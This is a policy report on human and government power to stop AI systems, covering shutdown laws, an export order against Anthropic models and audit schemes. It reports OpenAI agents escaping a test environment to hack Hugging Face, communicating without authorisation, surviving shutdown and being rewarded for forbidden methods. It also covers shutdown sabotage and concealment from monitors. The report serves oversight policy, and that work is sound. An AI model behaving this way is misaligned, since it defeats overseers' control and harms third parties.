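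South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to meet safety and transparency duties, including human supervision. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the competence and authority to overrule the machine, according to the same article. The wording is close to that of Article 26, but the proposal gives the affected person a right to the review.

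California nearly adopted a broader duty in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before starting training, developers of the largest models would have needed the means for a "full shutdown" of the training itself, the finished model and versions derived from it, as long as these remained in the developer's control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

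SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible for the off switch, including before release, so it could have covered tests like OpenAI's. Article 14 of the EU Act instead provides for control by the organisation that uses the finished product. Neither could have stopped copies of published weights from running on other people's machines. The AI Kill Switch Act would revive the developer's duty nationally if Congress passed it.

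### Does the overseer press the button?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against relying on a human overseer in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight they require. Studies had found that people defer to an algorithm's wrong advice, overrule its good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. Requiring oversight may therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and leaves the blame with the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would instead require a public agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review.

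Some of the oldest evidence comes from aviation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that professional pilots in flight-simulator studies made errors about 55% of the time when the automation missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, even though they could have checked it against other information. These pilots were experts at a task they performed regularly. The article, an opinion piece, argues that AI will make the problem worse over time because it takes over the work that keeps overseers in practice. A lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI may eventually get worse at noticing what is missing from them.

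*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

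That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on each case that had one. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but not enough. Still, the trial undermines the idea that a course on the limits of AI, which is roughly what many employers will offer under Article 26, is sufficient by itself.

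Other evidence suggests that human oversight can work. In a study of more than 32,000 medical scans, cited in the Forum's article on human judgment, radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten, making more than 500 correct overrides. These figures don't show how often radiologists agreed with the tool when both were wrong, but they contradict the claim in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that there is no evidence of human oversight working. Radiologists are also trained to read scans without help, so they can compare the tool's reading with their own.

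All these studies concern single answers. Stopping a whole system is easier in one way, because a repeated fault gives the overseer several chances to notice it. Someone who misses 55% of faults would have about an 83% chance of noticing at least one of three (1 − 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55) if each miss were independent. The real chance is probably lower, since a person who trusted the first wrong answer is likely to trust the next. Stopping the system is also harder than overruling one ranking, because it affects the whole department instead of one patient, and colleagues will want an explanation.

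### What the overseer needs

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many overseers fail because their employers give them an impossible job. In FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, the attorney Arthur Sidney observes that a reviewer may satisfy the legal requirement but lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. He wants agencies, before they start using a system, to name officials with the power to suspend it. Green and Sidney agree that the presence of a human is little evidence of effective oversight. They disagree about how much overseers would improve under better conditions, and a deployer can partly settle that question for its own staff.

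Training should include practice at catching faults, since the doctors in Pakistan had learned about AI's errors and still followed its wrong advice. The hospital could plant a few wrong rankings in a training version of the triage system and count how many each nurse catches. The counts would also give Green the evidence he asks for. If the nurses catch only one in five, the hospital should not rely on them as a safeguard, even if they all have training certificates.

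It is easier to check whether a reviewer has enough time. A reviewer who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can examine fewer than a quarter of them. The employer then has to hire more reviewers, send them only the doubtful cases, or admit that most decisions get no review. Some systems act too fast for human review. For them, the US market access rule is a better model, because people set limits beforehand and software blocks whatever exceeds them.

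The person present when a fault appears has to have the authority to stop the system. The trading rules come close by keeping compliance staff in constant contact with whoever holds the kill function. In the hospital, the senior nurse on each shift would need written permission to stop the system and inform a manager afterwards.

Protection is the hardest to provide. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it, but a nurse who switches off a system that turns out to be working properly has not reported a breach. The hospital could promise not to discipline anyone who stops the system in good faith. Many airlines make pilots a similar promise about abandoning a landing, yet pilots still rarely break off an unstable approach, so a promise alone may not change much. Regular practice might do more. If the hospital switched the triage system off for an hour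 each month, nurses would stay practised at ranking patients themselves, and stopping the system would no longer be unusual.

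## When can a government order an AI system switched off?

A government sometimes tries to shut down an AI system when the people who run it cannot or will not. The United States has no law written for this purpose, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used export controls against two AI models, and both went offline worldwide. A bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The European Union can already order them, but it does not seem to have used this power against an AI model.

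### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

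Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government's reasons came out piecemeal. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and showed how to exploit one of them. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's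 own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputed both the facts and the procedure. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

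Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted the government to do this through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but no such process existed.

The models came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

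In exchange for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic made three undertakings, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often, and it promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. A letter about exports thus led to an agreement on how Anthropic would test and supervise future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

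### An export law used as an off switch

The main advantage of export law was speed. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

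It is doubtful whether the law allowed this. Export controls cover goods, software and "technology", and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But somebody who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department itself treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the government lacked this power.

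The order's scope was another problem. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national.

Commerce could argue that access gives the technology away, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court decided the matter, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

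Even if the order was lawful, export law was poorly suited to the problem. It restricts access by nationality, but anyone who knew how to get around Fable 5's safeguards could have done so, including Americans in the United States. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have cut off a Canadian hospital while leaving an American criminal with access. It would also have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom, Rozenshtein notes, might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

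The letter also came without the procedure a shutdown needs. Lutnick did not have to publish his reasons, say what would end the order or arrange any warning for customers. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not have to approve such a letter. Six days after the order, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) to ask what evidence he had relied on, whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

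The government has just shown what it can do to a company that refuses, so its voluntary scheme for reviewing other developers' models is only partly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up the scheme, in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Kessler nevertheless told the House committee that companies are now aware that his bureau can restrict the spread of their models if they stay out of the scheme. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

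### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was one of the four House members who wrote to Lutnick. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would explicitly give the Secretary of Homeland Security a shutdown power. The details below follow the 13 July draft that Lieu posted.

The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would have to update these definitions every year. The revenue test already needs clarifying, because "such technology" could mean a single model or all of a company's large models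 together. Under the first reading, Fable 5 would have escaped, because it was three days old when Anthropic switched it off and had no revenue from the previous year. Under the second, Anthropic would probably have qualified.

Companies covered by the bill must be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department must also consider requiring milder steps that match the severity of the risk, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It must weigh the danger of any of these steps disrupting critical infrastructure.

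The Secretary may order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has occurred.

| Covered incident | Example |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | A shutdown command fails because an agent has tampered with it |
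| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage | An agent that manages a power grid causes a long blackout |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent falsifies the record that its monitor reads |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | An agent asked to cut a firm's costs starts cancelling its insurance |

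The thresholds are uneven. Unintended damage counts only if it reaches $100 million, while loss of control counts even if it causes no damage and, read literally, includes many ordinary faults. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a major model over one cancelled policy, but the Secretary is the first to decide what is proportionate.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model afterwards and the company restart it if the order proves mistaken. The department must then verify the shutdown through an audit, remote data, an inspection or other forensic review. This is sensible because OpenAI found another saved version of its model running several days after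 it believed it had stopped every version.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, although Lieu and his colleagues had asked Lutnick for such criteria in June.

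Fines run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company covered earns $500 million a year from its models, so the higher fine is more than 14 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine and keep a model running. In that case, the department could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

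### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face two days before Lieu introduced the bill, yet the bill might not have covered it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in an internal evaluation. OpenAI could argue that all of it was part of the test. Homeland Security could answer that the test ended when the agents left the isolated environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The department has the better argument, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

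Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises a further difficulty: the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model. That defence may be incomplete, because one of the two models involved in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI was already supplying to selected partners.

The department would also have had to fit the break-in into one of the four kinds. Nobody is known to have died, and proving $100 million of damage would have taken time, if it was possible at all. Loss of control seems the closest fit. But OpenAI said the evaluation prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, so its lawyers could claim that it had intended the goal but not the target.

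A better-drafted bill would not have stopped the attack. The Secretary can act only once an incident has occurred, and nobody knew whose agents they were while they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version. An order would have mattered only if OpenAI had refused to stop or had wanted to restart too soon.

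On 26 November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic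 risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The European powers

Article 79 of the EU AI Act lets national authorities withdraw or recall AI systems that do not comply with the Act. Suppose a hospital's triage software keeps ranking sick children too low. If the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices unsafe products, has sufficient reason to think the software endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the software complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority gives the responsible company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict the software on the national market, withdraw it or recall it. Other member states and the European Commission then normally have three months to object.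 Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

Fifteen working days is three weeks, longer than Fable 5 was offline. The procedure suits a faulty product better than an emergency, and for the first few days the children would depend on the hospital to suspend the software. The authority will also have little to enforce until the rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

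Article 93 concerns general-purpose models such as Fable 5, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. It may then request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of fines at the top American daily rate.

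A developer can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. Commerce obtained something similar from Anthropic, but the Commission would act by formal decision, under a procedure published in advance.

| Power | Who decides | What has to happen first | Known use against an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | An internal finding of risk and a letter | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
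| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident and consultation with two other officials | None, still a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | An evaluation that finds a breach, then up to 15 working days for the company to act | None known |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A judgment that the measure is necessary and appropriate, probably after an evaluation and a dialogue | None known |

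Europe's powers to stop an AI model do not help it keep one available. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, European customers lost access too, and no EU authority had any say in the decision. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

### Objections to a state off switch

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes, and the Fable 5 case gives some reason to worry about this. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government planned no similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the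 public, which gave it a strong reason to end the dispute. None of this proves a political motive. Amazon's researchers had found a real weakness, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. But he had not published his reasons, so outsiders could not judge them.

Refusing to pass a shutdown law would not remove the danger, since Lutnick acted under an existing law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework with meaningful standards, and Lieu's bill partly does this by listing grounds for a shutdown, requiring a report to Congress and naming a court. The bill's weak point is that an order can stay in force indefinitely while the company waits for a judge. If orders lapsed after ten days unless a court extended them, the government could still act quickly but would have much less leverage over the company.

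Another objection is that switching off a model harms everyone who depends on it. Greenberg Traurig warned that software set to adopt the newest model automatically was especially exposed to the June order. The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. A model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would be much harder to switch off.

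Lieu's bill only partly deals with this. The department must consider backups when it writes its rules, but the Secretary can issue an order even if no backup exists. Companies must notify users after an order arrives, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown after its booking agent has already stopped. Checking models before release would avoid some of these shutdowns. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine powerful models before anyone depends on them. Such a review cannot find faults that appear only in use.

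Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objects that a mandatory kill switch would give a false sense of safety. A company could meet the requirement, advertise its compliance, and still have staff who fail to notice a problem or hesitate to act on it. Perez's incident figures partly support him. A missing switch explained few of the failures to stop a system overall, but most of the failures to stop systems that act on their own. The sensible remedy is to test the switch. EU trading firms must test theirs every year, but Lieu's bill requires companies only to "maintain a technical capability", not to test it.

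The most serious objection is that these powers don't cover many of the systems that could do harm. A developer can't recall published weights, even if ordered to, and one that gives its model away may earn too little from it to meet the $500 million test. The bill could cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, but Homeland Security would struggle to enforce an order against servers abroad. Models still in testing are largely outside both Lieu's bill and the EU Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

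R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That claim is too strong, because Fable 5 was offline by midnight. Anthropic held the only usable copies, on servers it controlled or rented, and its control of them was enough of a chokepoint. The argument is much stronger for models with published weights, which have no single point of control. Defenders of a shutdown law can fairly reply that most of the largest models run only where their owners allow, and that power over those models is worth having, though that power would not be enough.

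### Halting the chips instead

Every copy of a large model needs advanced chips, whoever holds the weights, so some researchers would build a way to halt models into the chips. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described one such design in 2024, called offline licensing. Each chip would contain a secure component that counts the chip's work and checks for a valid licence. The licensing authority would sign each licence, which would work on only one chip and allow a fixed amount of computing. Once the chip had used that amount, it would stop until its owner loaded another licence. The chip would not need an internet connection, and the authority would not need to know where it was. The authority would halt a data centre by no longer issuing licences for its chips.

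In principle, requiring chips to have renewable licences would reach systems that an order to a developer misses, including published weights, unreleased models and foreign operators. The scheme would be slow or fragile, depending on the length of the licence. If a licence allowed 30 days of work, a dangerous model could run for up to 30 days after the authority decided to halt it. If it allowed one hour, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 2.4 million licences a day, and a breakdown at the licensing authority would stop everything on those chips, including hospital software. The licence would apply to a chip regardless of which model it was running, so the authority could not halt one model and spare the rest.

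In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export bureau announced a rule on remote access to advanced American chips (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, data centres anywhere in the world need a licence if they provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule can make a service illegal, but it doesn't give the government a way to halt a data centre or its chips.

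Commerce again acted without a new statute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law and that the bureau's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule formally removed the export control on the weights of advanced models. Rozenshtein had thought weights were the aspect of an AI model that best fitted export law.

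The main difficulty with offline licensing is that the chip's owner can tamper with it. A government that wanted to keep its models running could take chips apart in a laboratory for as long as it liked, and a method that defeated the licence on one chip might work on every other chip of the same design. Manufacturers could make the secure component destroy itself when somebody tampers with it, but this protection is unproven against a well-funded state. The millions of advanced chips already in use have no licensing component, so their owners could keep running a model that had been ordered off until the chips wore out.

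## Who can audit an AI system, and can an auditor stop it?

A government or customer deciding whether to stop an AI system usually has to rely on the account given by the firm that built it. Auditors offer an independent account of what the system did. American states, members of Congress and AI companies produced several audit schemes in 2026. None appears to let the auditor stop a system, so an auditor who wants one stopped has to persuade somebody with the power to do it.

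### Tests, audits and investigations

People use the word "audit" for several jobs. If a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency, for example, a tester would give it a few thousand invented patients and count how often it ranks a sick child too low. An auditor of procedures would check whether the hospital had given anyone the authority to switch the software off, and whether anyone read its logs. An incident investigator would try to find out why one particular child waited four hours. A good result in one job is weak evidence about the others, since a hospital with perfect paperwork can still be running dangerous software.

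An auditor of procedures can do much of the work with documents and interviews, but an incident investigator needs far more. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has listed what investigators need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct what happened, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also have the model retrained without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

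Transcripts only show what a model did on one occasion. Running the model helps establish whether it would do the same again, and training records may explain why. Staff can explain decisions that aren't in any log, such as why somebody let a test continue after an alert.

Access to an AI system is of little use if the auditor isn't independent of the developer. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. If the developer also controls publication, serious faults the auditor finds may never be made public.

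### The terms of the METR and Redwood review

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. The analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers spent six days on the work at OpenAI's offices. They reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, the day OpenAI shut down the last version of the main model, so no version was left for them to stop.

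METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. The table compares those terms with what an investigator needs.

| Need | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved |
| Logs | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
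| Training records | Outside the agreed scope |
| Staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Independent pay | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Independent appointment | OpenAI invited them and set the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| Freedom to publish | They could describe the scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

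OpenAI set the investigation period at 26 June to 13 July, explaining that a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Virtually every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, which is why some accounts describe a window of only a week. OpenAI's dates are reasonable for a study of the attack itself, but they leave out agents' unauthorised communication in training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

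The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore report what the agents had done, but not whether the people responsible for them should have acted sooner. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour. Axios reported that OpenAI examined this itself and found that training may have inadvertently reinforced the behaviour, because some agents received rewards after using methods they were not meant to use. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

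OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them a much broader set. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who has to rely on records the developer selects could use a similar check.

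OpenAI withheld the main model because it had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. It told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but it also prevents anyone from testing whether the behaviour would recur. A developer could plan ahead to allow supervised experiments on a locked model.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators caught it making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An auditor who depends on the developer's model to read the evidence is not fully independent, even if the developer pays them nothing.

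METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report flags. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, while a private version had over 100. In a footnote, the investigators admit that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, and there is no sign that they hid anything serious. But if careful researchers who took no fee felt this pressure, an auditor who depends on such contracts for income would probably feel it more.

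These terms were weak by the standard of METR's own list. But OpenAI had no duty to give anyone access, and the investigators believe the review sets a strong precedent.

### What Congress asked for and what it got

On 10 August, Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui and 27 other House members asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions, including when the company could have halted the attack and what that would have required (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

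OpenAI replied on 31 August without the logs. Its reply pointed the members to a conference talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. He listed questions that remained open, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident, and what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took.

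Casar mentions no reason that OpenAI gave for withholding the logs. A fair reason not to publish them is that raw logs of a successful break-in could contain passwords, private data and methods that other attackers could copy. That reason does not apply to sharing them with an auditor who is bound to keep them confidential.

Senator Blumenthal of Connecticut (2026) asked on 9 September whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and why it had given them data for only a limited period. He also asked about nearly 20,000 messages, apparently left by OpenAI's agents, that outside researchers had found on an abandoned German website, and whether METR and Redwood had received data on them.

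METR and Redwood could follow the agents' motives because the models wrote out their reasoning in words. Blumenthal writes that OpenAI described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers had warned that technical changes in it could make a similar investigation harder. Better terms would not fix this problem, because even an auditor with full access to the logs learns much less if the logs no longer show how the model reached its decisions.

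These letters were requests that OpenAI could decline at little legal risk. A subpoena is harder to ignore, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI one in August, Axios reported. Committee chairs in Congress can usually issue subpoenas too, so the next request for the logs may carry more force once Democrats take control in January 2027.

### The audit schemes of 2026

If auditors had a legal right of access, they would not depend on an invitation. The schemes differ greatly in how much legal access they provide. Table entries marked "probably" are inferred from the nature of the scheme.

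| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who gets the result | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | The attorney general can sue for a fine |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any company that wants an audit | Probably whatever the company agrees to show | Probably the company | Nothing automatic |
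| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Probably the developer | Probably records of compliance with the Act | Probably the developer and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary could suspend development, but only over an imminent catastrophe |
| White House Accord | Probably the company | Probably whatever the company agrees to show | Probably the company's board | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably the company | Probably work in progress | Probably the company | The company decides |

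Illinois has the strictest audit rule. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which train the most powerful models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the law's biggest departure from similar laws in California and New York. The audits are annual and begin in January 2028.

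The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, lets the developer pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the bill requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

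The Illinois audit checks procedures. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass while its models remained dangerous. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has given senior staff real power to carry out its procedures. This is useful because an auditor could ask, for instance, who may halt a test overnight, which OpenAI had not settled in June 2026.

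In Illinois, a bad audit report leads to recommendations and perhaps a lawsuit, which only the attorney general can bring. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest developer covered has annual revenue of just over $500 million, so it takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Publicity may be a stronger sanction than the fine. The audit clause doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor after a harsh report.

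California has started by building a supply of qualified auditors. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" and to designate the auditors that meet them. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company may still want an audit, because if somebody later sues it for harm, a court can treat the fact that it was audited to a recognised standard as relevant. These auditors report to the state every year on their methods and funding. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

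The two states' approaches would work better together. The California agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation over conflicts of interest or misrepresentation, so an auditor risks more than losing a client. If Illinois accepted only auditors designated under such a system, its developers could still choose among them but would find it harder to choose a lenient one.

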